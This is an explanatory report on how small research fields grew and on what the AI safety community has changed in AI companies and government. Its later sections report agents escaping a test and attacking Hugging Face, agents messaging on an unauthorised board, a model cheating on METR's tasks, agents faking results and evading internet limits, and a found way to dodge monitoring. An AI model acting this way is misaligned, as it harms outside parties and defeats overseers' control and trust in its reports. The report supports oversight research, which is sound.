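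When government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics, bioethicists were the obvious people to ask. They also wrote the textbooks. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, says the new medical technologies were just as disruptive in Europe, but medical societies there kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists remained second-tier authorities. This suggests that American bioethics owed much of its success to doctors leaving the subject to others, and that the same money would have achieved less in Britain or the Netherlands.

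Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious ways to build a field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, often work. He also concluded that fields differ enormously in who pays for them, how actively the funders direct the work, and how much of their growth comes from outside events.

He warned that his summary of bioethics "might be substantially wrong" and that his other summaries were even more likely to be. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the history of the conservative legal movement. His first conclusion is still useful evidence that the obvious methods can work, but it doesn't give a success rate.

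### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, which loosely resemble brain cells. In the early 2000s, most computer scientists thought neural networks were a dead end. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a programme on them in 2004. Hinton led the programme for ten years, and its early members included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng.

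About 15 people presented the idea to CIFAR at a hotel in Vancouver. Mel Silverman, who advised the institute on which programmes to fund, was a physician and didn't share the computer scientists' low opinion of neural networks. He noticed that the others went quiet whenever Hinton spoke. CIFAR agreed to provide about $10 million over ten years, which works out to less than $70,000 a year for each person in the room.

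That sum could not have paid for 15 laboratories, but it didn't need to, because the members had university posts. Canada's national research council for science and engineering had also funded Hinton after he moved to Toronto in 1987, so CIFAR's admirers exaggerate when they sometimes describe it as practically the only organisation that supported the work. CIFAR mainly brought together people who were isolated in their own departments. It also ran a summer school, which started with 28 students in 2005 and had more than 2,700 alumni two decades later.

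CIFAR kept funding Hinton's programme before it had a famous result. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* shows that the institute first renewed it in 2008, four years before the programme's most famous success. CIFAR's programmes run for five years at a time, and most are renewed at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*.

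That success came in an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label wasn't among the program's five best guesses. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported an error rate of 15.3% in the 2012 contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers ran the contest for their own field, so sceptics could hardly claim that Hinton's circle had designed it to suit itself.

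Some of the techniques came from the group. Hinton and a colleague had worked on a simpler kind of unit that let networks learn several times faster, and the team wrote that it could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional kind. Another recent technique, dropout, randomly switched off half the units in some layers during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. The team also used convolutional networks, a design LeCun had worked on since the 1980s.

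The data and the chips came from elsewhere. Other researchers had collected the photographs from the web and hired online workers to label them, which gave the team about 1.2 million training images. A network took five to six days to train on two graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected to get better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". (GPUs are graphics chips.)

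Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that unsuitable hardware was a large part of why neural networks took so long to succeed. Most of the algorithms had existed for decades, but ordinary processors were badly suited to multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Graphics chips can do many of these multiplications at once. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

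Hinton's group wasn't the first to use graphics chips. Hooker cites neural network research that used them as early as 2004, and Krizhevsky and colleagues noted that their two-chip design resembled one by Dan Cireşan's group in Switzerland. Without Hinton's group, somebody else would probably have had a similar result within a few years. This is a guess, since Hooker concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared with different hardware.

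Chips and data therefore seem to have largely determined when neural networks succeeded. The group probably brought the breakthrough forward somewhat, and it certainly affected who was ready to use it. Even CIFAR, which has reason to emphasise its own role, credits better computing power as well as the researchers' persistence. Even a modest acceleration of such an important technology would be a very large return on about $1 million a year.

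### Molecular biology

Warren Weaver, an applied mathematician, took over the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. The division had supported good scientists in many areas until its money ran out. Weaver thought this spread the money too thinly. He had seen methods from physics transform chemistry and expected them to do the same for biology, where researchers still relied mainly on the optical microscope.

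He devoted about 80% of the division's budget to this idea for roughly two decades. The subject had no established name, so in 1938 he called it molecular biology. The historian Lily Kay estimated that the programme spent about $25 million in the United States from 1932 to 1959. That is a little under $1 million a year, similar to CIFAR's spending on neural networks, although a dollar then bought roughly ten times as much.

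Many of the important early experiments in molecular biology failed or barely worked, and Weaver had little to show for his first five years. As late as 1948, the physicist Leo Szilard was wondering whether the field was too risky to enter. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA five years later.

The Rockefeller Foundation had funded 15 of the 18 scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work in molecular biology by 1965, on average about 20 years before they won. This is good evidence that Weaver and his advisers could recognise talent early, but weaker evidence that their money made the difference, because a foundation that supports most of a field's leading laboratories will have supported most of its prizewinners even if they would have succeeded anyway. To measure the effect of the funding, one would also need to know how Weaver's other grantees and the scientists he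 refused fared.

Weaver was one of several people and funders who helped the field grow. Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria recruited talented young scientists one at a time over many years. Britain's Medical Research Council supported the Cambridge laboratory where Watson and Crick worked. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that other writers had exaggerated the foundation's part in creating the field.

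Weaver's programme had the advantage that physicists and chemists already had powerful instruments for studying very small things, while biologists had important questions about heredity that their own instruments couldn't answer. Weaver could pay people to bring the two together rather than wait for it to happen by chance.

### Free-market economics

Advocates of free markets had to wait longer. In 1938, 26 scholars met in Paris to discuss how to revive economic liberalism, which was losing ground to central planning, but the Second World War interrupted their work. In 1947, the economist Friedrich Hayek brought together a larger group and founded the Mont Pelerin Society.

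Hayek had become famous with *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), which reached a huge audience through an abridged version in *Reader's Digest*. But he thought his allies should concentrate on academics, journalists and other people who shape opinion, and shouldn't expect quick political results. Antony Fisher, a British businessman who had read the abridged book, took his advice and founded a think tank, the Institute of Economic Affairs, in 1955. Other think tanks followed, including the Heritage Foundation in Washington in 1973.

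Some of the most effective money went to universities. Hayek arranged for a private fund to bring Aaron Director to the University of Chicago, where he helped found law and economics, the use of economic theory to analyse legal rules. Henry Manne, a law professor, later ran economics seminars for judges, and 40% of American federal judges had attended one by 1990. The seminars attracted people with different politics because they were intellectually stimulating.

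For about 25 years after the Mont Pelerin Society first met in 1947, governments mostly moved away from the free-market policies its members favoured. In the 1970s, the post-war monetary system collapsed and many countries suffered high inflation and high unemployment together. Many people concluded that Keynesian economics, which most governments had relied on, had failed. By then, free-market economists had detailed alternatives and supporters in universities, newspapers and ministries. Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979, 32 years after the society's first meeting, and Ronald Reagan won the American presidency the following year.

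Muehlhauser finds this account roughly right but thinks it leaves out a lot of luck and understates the role of business. Free-market policies tend to benefit large companies and rich people, who can afford to promote them and did so aggressively from the 1970s. He suspects their support may be the single most important reason for the movement's success. If so, the same strategy could fail for a field whose ideas don't make anyone richer.

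Business support alone can't explain the timing, since companies would also have welcomed lower taxes and less regulation in the 1950s. Rich allies could also be a handicap. The first conservative public-interest law firms in America had close ties to local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever government intervention suited their own companies. In a 1980 report, the lawyer Michael Horowitz advised donors that the movement should depend less on business and invest in long-term intellectual work. Later firms that followed this approach won far more important cases. This history is relevant to AI safety, which may soon rely on wealth from AI companies.

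Environmentalism shows that a movement can succeed without rich beneficiaries. It often obstructed powerful companies, and much of what it protected, such as wilderness, had no economic value to its supporters. But it had mass public support, which free-market economists lacked in 1947. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution as one of the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% to 53%.

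### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would place atoms precisely and could build almost any object that physics allows. The same year, he co-founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for the technology. His detailed technical book, *Nanosystems*, came out six years later, in 1992.

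Large government funding arrived in 2000, when President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In December 2003, President Bush signed a law that authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. (Muehlhauser dates the initiative to 2003.) Hardly any of the money went to Drexler's programme. Most of it paid for more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and that work is now what people usually mean by nanotechnology. The week Bush signed the law, a chemistry magazine published an exchange in which the Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley told Drexler that his assemblers could not work.

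The simplest explanation is that Smalley was right, and Muehlhauser accepts that doubts about feasibility may fully explain the field's slow growth. He also found that Drexler's circle may have made its position worse in several ways. It attracted wide media attention before doing much technical work, which annoyed chemists who thought their own research deserved the attention more. Some chemists wrongly suspected that the publicity had brought the circle a lot of money. The circle was also dismissive of the mainstream scientists it most needed to recruit from, and those scientists worked to keep it out.

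Research called nanotechnology grew very quickly after 2000. Drexler's circle had made the word exciting enough for politicians to fund research under that name, but couldn't control who used it. Established laboratories were far better placed to win the grants because they had better equipment and reputations.

Cryonics provoked even more hostility. Its supporters preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. By the mid-2010s, companies had preserved only about 250 people in half a century. Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, called cryonicists frauds and changed a professional society's rules to exclude them. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Most of this account comes from a cryonicist, who may be biased. The hostility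 probably discouraged some people from joining the field, but a single successful revival would have helped it far more than better relations with cryobiologists.

### The failures nobody remembers

Historians tend to study successful groups, and small groups that failed may leave few records. A study of only successful groups will find many patient funders and determined leaders, but it can't show that these caused the success, because the failed groups may have had them too.

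Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 small fields began in the same period and 900 of them had a patient backer:

| | Grew | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a patient backer | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Without one | 5 | 95 | 5% |

A historian who studied only the 50 successes would find that 90% of them had a patient backer and might mistakenly conclude that patience explained their success, when it made no difference. Anyone who drew that conclusion would also be far too optimistic, since 19 out of 20 patient backers got nothing.

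Muehlhauser's sources already underrepresented obscure failures. One of the collections he searched was an earlier Open Philanthropy review of "100 of the highest-achieving foundation initiatives", and his preference for well-documented cases filtered out more of these failures. Including cryonics and nanotechnology corrects this bias a little, but they are unusually famous for fields that stayed small, with books about them and supporters who are still active.

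The neural network and molecular biology cases are at least as selective. CIFAR has run research programmes since the 1980s, and Research Money describes Hinton's as its most notable success, so that programme doesn't show how well CIFAR's method usually works. The free-market economists' long wait looks wise because a suitable crisis came, but followers of Henry George, who proposed replacing other taxes with a tax on land in 1879, are still waiting after almost 150 years.

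A fair sample of small fields would start with a list written before the outcomes were known. For example, a researcher could take every proposal for a new programme that a large funder received in 1985, including those it refused, and count the people working in each field 30 years later. The researcher would need to define success in advance and include fields that merged with others or changed their names. Comparing proposals that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it would give some idea of how much the money mattered.

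Nobody seems to have studied a sample of research fields that includes the ones that stayed marginal. The closest equivalent may be the sociologist William Gamson's 1975 study of protest movements. He examined 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945, sampled from a much longer list of organisations, so his study included many that had failed. However, he compiled the list from history books, so it left out groups that no historian had noticed.

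Selection bias makes it almost impossible to estimate how often small fields succeed, but we can still learn from a single case how one succeeded. Selection bias also makes a list of traits that successful fields share less informative than a comparison within a case, such as Baker's comparison of bioethics in America and Europe.

### Which factors recur

An outside change helped each field that grew. Neural network researchers needed graphics chips and large datasets, molecular biologists used tools from physics, and free-market economists benefited from the economic crisis of the 1970s. American bioethicists benefited from new medical technology that the medical profession didn't want to discuss. None of these groups could have created its opportunity alone, though Weaver came closest in molecular biology because he could pay for the instruments and the people to use them.

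Each of these fields also had trained people and usable work ready when the opportunity came. Building these up took about 10 to 30 years, much longer than most grants last. The early backers were often outsiders to the discipline they were challenging. Silverman was a physician who funded computer science, Weaver was a mathematician who funded biology, and bioethics depended on foundations rather than medical societies. Outsiders are less likely to share a profession's prejudices, but they are also less likely to notice when its members are right.

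Cryonics and Drexler's nanotechnology stayed marginal even though donors have supported them for decades. They had nothing that outsiders had to take seriously, because nobody could revive a frozen patient or build a molecular assembler. By contrast, Hinton's students could win a computer vision contest, and bioethicists could give a hospital or a court advice it needed that week.

Other factors differed from field to field. Some fields grew without good relations with neighbouring experts, though such relations surely help. Most computer scientists thought Hinton's group was wasting its time, and many doctors resented bioethicists. Publicity seems to have hurt nanotechnology and cryonics, but it helped environmentalism, and a popular book brought Hayek one of his most useful allies. Funding also varied widely. The John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million on American geriatrics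 by 2012, many times what foundations spent on early bioethics.

Even a good strategy isn't always necessary. Weaver and Hayek both had one and kept to it for decades, but one of American environmentalists' greatest successes was largely an accident. Senator Henry Jackson was responsible for the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and the main environmental groups had almost nothing to do with it. They noticed only later that a vague passage about environmental impact statements allowed them to sue federal agencies, and those lawsuits became one of their most important weapons.

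## What has the AI safety community changed inside AI companies?

People who feared advanced AI helped found three of the companies that now lead its development. They also invented a training method behind modern chatbots and shaped how companies test for dangerous abilities. They have had much less success getting companies to slow down. The pauses of 2026 came only after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into another company's systems.

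Each claim of influence depends on who acted, what changed and whether the company would have done the same anyway. Commercial interest makes the last of these hard to judge. For instance, customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so a company has reason to fix this even if nobody on its staff worries about human extinction.

### The founding of three companies

Shane Legg had written about the dangers of machine superintelligence before he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg and Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped organise. Tallinn invested too, hoping to keep the founders interested in safety. Few investors at the time would back a company aiming for human-level AI, so the community probably helped DeepMind start sooner, though a founder as able as Hassabis might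 well have found the money elsewhere.

Fear of AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Without that fear, its researchers would still have worked on AI, but probably not in a new laboratory meant to counter Google.

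The AI safety community's influence is clearest at Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and they had little other reason to leave such a successful company. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and FTX invested about $500 million the following year.

Founders who worry about safety can still end up racing other companies. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. The race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

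### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the work it funded. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations that best combined leading research with an explicit aim of building transformative AI, and it wanted influence at one of them.

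Critics thought OpenAI gained more from the grant than Open Philanthropy did. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that the money meant little to OpenAI, which mainly gained a safety funder's approval. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties make it harder to judge a grant impartially, though they also help people work together.

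In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, someone who apparently knew the negotiations recalled that Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy join but didn't need it to. The same person said Karnofsky made room for safety concerns on the board, but it is hard to establish what any one director changes. If OpenAI didn't need the money, the grant can't have sped it up much. The grant gave Open Philanthropy access and perhaps gave OpenAI some respectability.

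In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Karnofsky had left the board by then, but its members included Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. Toner lost her seat. The board had full legal authority over the company, but that was of little use once employees and investors opposed its decision.

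### Learning from human preferences

In 2017, Christiano and five co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to teach an AI system what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. Suppose a simulated robot has to learn to do a backflip. It moves at random at first. A person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one in each pair. A second program, called a reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict the person's choices. If two clips score R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂), so equal scores give 50% and a lead of one point gives 73%. The robot then practises by trial and error to earn higher scores, while the person compares new clips and the reward model improves. The backflip took about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of the person's time.

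Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to language by asking people to compare written answers. In early 2022, OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach.

Safety researchers developed RLHF, and Christiano meant it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. People disagree about whether it did more for safety or for sales. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to the free chat interface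 and to improvements in the underlying model. He thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well as RLHF.

OpenAI had released two models that allowed a rough comparison, one trained on answers that reviewers had rated highly and the other trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest gains from the second. Another commenter found ChatGPT far better at conversation than the first model, but the models may also have differed in their training data. Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users in February 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but his argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

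Companies needed something like RLHF to sell chatbots, and Christiano thought somebody was bound to develop it. Safety researchers therefore probably brought it forward by a few years at most. RLHF also only partly solves the problem they cared about. It rewards answers that people like, so a model can score well by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. Christiano's defence is that researchers have to build the simple solution before they can study how it fails.

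### Testing for dangerous abilities

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, grew out of a research centre that Christiano founded after he left OpenAI. In early 2023, its staff tested GPT-4 before release to see whether the model could copy itself and acquire money or computing power. Apollo Research, which started in London the same year, tests whether models deceive the people who train them. In McAleese's 2025 count, neither group had more than 40 full-time-equivalent staff.

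METR's best-known measurement is the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes people. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in 2026, on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the result was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. The companies' own frameworks rely on tests of this kind, so a model that cheats on them makes the frameworks less reliable too.

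Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help. The policy named dangerous abilities, required tests for them and committed Anthropic to pause if a model passed a threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. OpenAI adopted a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

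The idea that a particular test result should trigger a particular obligation came from the safety community, and it is one of the clearest changes the community has made inside AI companies. Companies would probably have published some kind of safety policy anyway, because governments had begun to ask for one, but a policy written only to please governments could have consisted of general principles.

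### Promises that did not last

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In October 2024, OpenAI also closed a group that advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI.

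Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop development whenever safeguards were inadequate, less than two and a half years after making it. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That makes the new commitment to pause a weak constraint in a close race, though Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since pausing alone could let a less careful company take the lead.

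The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed several. Disclosure has already raised the question of whether Anthropic has passed the threshold in its own policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks it has.

### The Hugging Face investigation

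In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises their findings. About 700 agents, not the one or two suggested by earlier accounts, had attacked over six days, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

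OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a conference three weeks earlier, so the public would have learned something without the outsiders. They revealed the scale of the attack and provided a 91-page account that OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI's own account was 37 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigation's team of three had only six days on site, spread over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Team member Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI had also limited the inquiry to events between 7 and 13 July, which presumably left out most of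 the training that made the agents under investigation behave as they did.

METR has since proposed that outside experts lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had previously documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results.

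In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Because two outsiders found the flaws in three weeks, this is the best evidence that a very small group can directly improve a company's defences, although OpenAI's engineers might have found the same flaws eventually.

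The incident created demand for these investigations, and OpenAI needed someone credible to conduct them. METR and Redwood were ready because donors had paid for years of work on evaluations and on controlling untrustworthy AI before any company urgently needed that work.

### The employees' letter and the training pauses

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), a hostile commentary, puts the number at over 1,200 and describes the letter as a plea to the White House to slow down the signatories' own companies.

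The letter is more persuasive because most signatories stood to gain from their employers' growth. A slowdown at every company would cost them less than one at their own company alone, but financial self-interest would still be a strange reason to request one. Employees also have unusual power in this industry. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman as CEO after most of the company's employees threatened to quit.

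The letter may have influenced Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" had nearly the same title. But he had worried about AI for many years, and by September he was also responding to incidents from that summer.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September, the company announced a broader pause in training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

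Argument alone had not brought about a pause before. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Three years later, companies stopped some of their work within weeks of discovering that their own agents had attacked outsiders. The incidents therefore seem to have been the main cause of these pauses. Commercial interest, which usually discourages pauses, also favoured them this time, because another break-in could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The safety community's arguments probably helped managers recognise the incidents as a loss of control rather than a series of ordinary bugs.

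### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay, Amodei also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR and Apollo had long wanted deeper access, but the companies also faced several other pressures at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions California's lawsuit over 80 alleged incidents and a White House agreement that committed companies to independent assessments. Evaluators also suit the companies commercially, because they offer some reassurance without stopping development.

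Anthropic has mostly kept its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to the redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over publication.

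Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. By contrast, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation in its partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

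METR had good access in an earlier project, when its researchers spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. On 5 November they reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because AI was helping. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) adds that METR thought Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

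Anthropic allowed this to come out two weeks before its stock market listing, which suggests some independence, though investors may like to hear how quickly a company is improving. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that explaining the speed-up would help rivals go faster. He may be right, but without that evidence outsiders have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

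OpenAI has kept its promise less well. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that examines their internals. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents these as pilots. The agreements differ a good deal from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Company | People and time | What it examines | Main limit |
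|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact narrowly |
| METR | OpenAI | Not stated | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only, less than METR proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models undermine their developers' control | OpenAI must approve which staff it talks to |
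| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from December | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not stated | Models' internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo can at least explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

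None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and this may be the most serious gap. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, apparently for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that just before he left, evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

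### Did the community speed up the race?

Some critics think these changes matter less than the community's part in creating the companies. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, because he interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but his claim largely fits the history. People who were afraid of AI backed DeepMind. Others founded OpenAI as a rival because they didn't trust Google with the technology, and a third group founded Anthropic, another rival, because they didn't trust OpenAI.

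Habryka made a similar charge about RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT's effect on the industry was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano replied that such estimates add up to far more than the actual growth, since transformers, Google's decisions and Microsoft's money all had large effects too. Language researchers at Google with no interest in alignment had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, and that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought it forward by a few days.

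Habryka thought this money was perhaps three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it went directly into general AI. If the delay grows in proportion, Christiano's one or two weeks become three to ten weeks. Even ten weeks would be a modest drawback if RLHF made later safety research much more productive, but nobody has measured that benefit.

Christiano also argued that holding back useful methods could make later progress faster and more abrupt, once companies noticed what they had missed. He preferred gradual progress, which would give researchers realistic systems to study before the most dangerous ones arrived. One commenter replied that this helps only if people use the extra time well, because reckless developers benefit from better tools too.

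These estimates concern one product and one technique, not the founding of three companies, which could easily have had a larger effect. Google had language models comparable to OpenAI's and was slow to release them, so without OpenAI the public race might have started a year or more later. It probably would have started eventually, because the success of neural networks depended so much on better chips and more data. A year is only a guess, but it would be several times Habryka's implied figure for RLHF.

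Rivalry between AI companies can weaken safety commitments even if it doesn't speed up progress. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause because competitors might not stop, and it had become one of the competitors that OpenAI and Google must consider. Defenders of Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google would be rivals without it. They can also say that rivalry sometimes spreads good practice, since OpenAI wrote its safety framework after Anthropic did and didn't promise to admit evaluators until Anthropic had promised the same. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise far more quickly than it matched the access Anthropic gave evaluators, and Anthropic couldn't make OpenAI do more by example.

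## What has the AI safety community changed in law and government, and against what opposition?

The AI safety community helped create government institutes that test advanced AI models. It also helped pass laws in California, New York and the European Union that make companies disclose how they manage severe risks. In the United States, it has repeatedly asked for stronger rules, such as liability for disasters, but has had to settle for disclosure requirements.

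The opposition has more lobbyists and better access to the White House, but no longer always has more money. In the 2026 elections, a network of political committees that favours AI regulation spent about $63 million, while its main opponent spent at least $54 million. Congress still hasn't passed a law on the safety of the most capable models.

### Britain's institute and the Bletchley summit

In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". The taskforce said it had one AI researcher in June 2023. Hogarth recruited more from companies and universities, and his advisers included Paul Christiano and Yoshua Bengio. That November, the government turned the taskforce into the permanent body now called the AI Security Institute.

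Safety researchers had unusual influence here because ministers wanted to act quickly and had almost no expertise of their own. The researchers didn't create that demand. ChatGPT had alarmed politicians, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had visited Downing Street in May, and Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, wanted a field in which Britain could lead. The government would probably have set up some kind of AI unit without the safety community, but the unit might well have concentrated on helping British companies use AI, and it would have struggled to find people who knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

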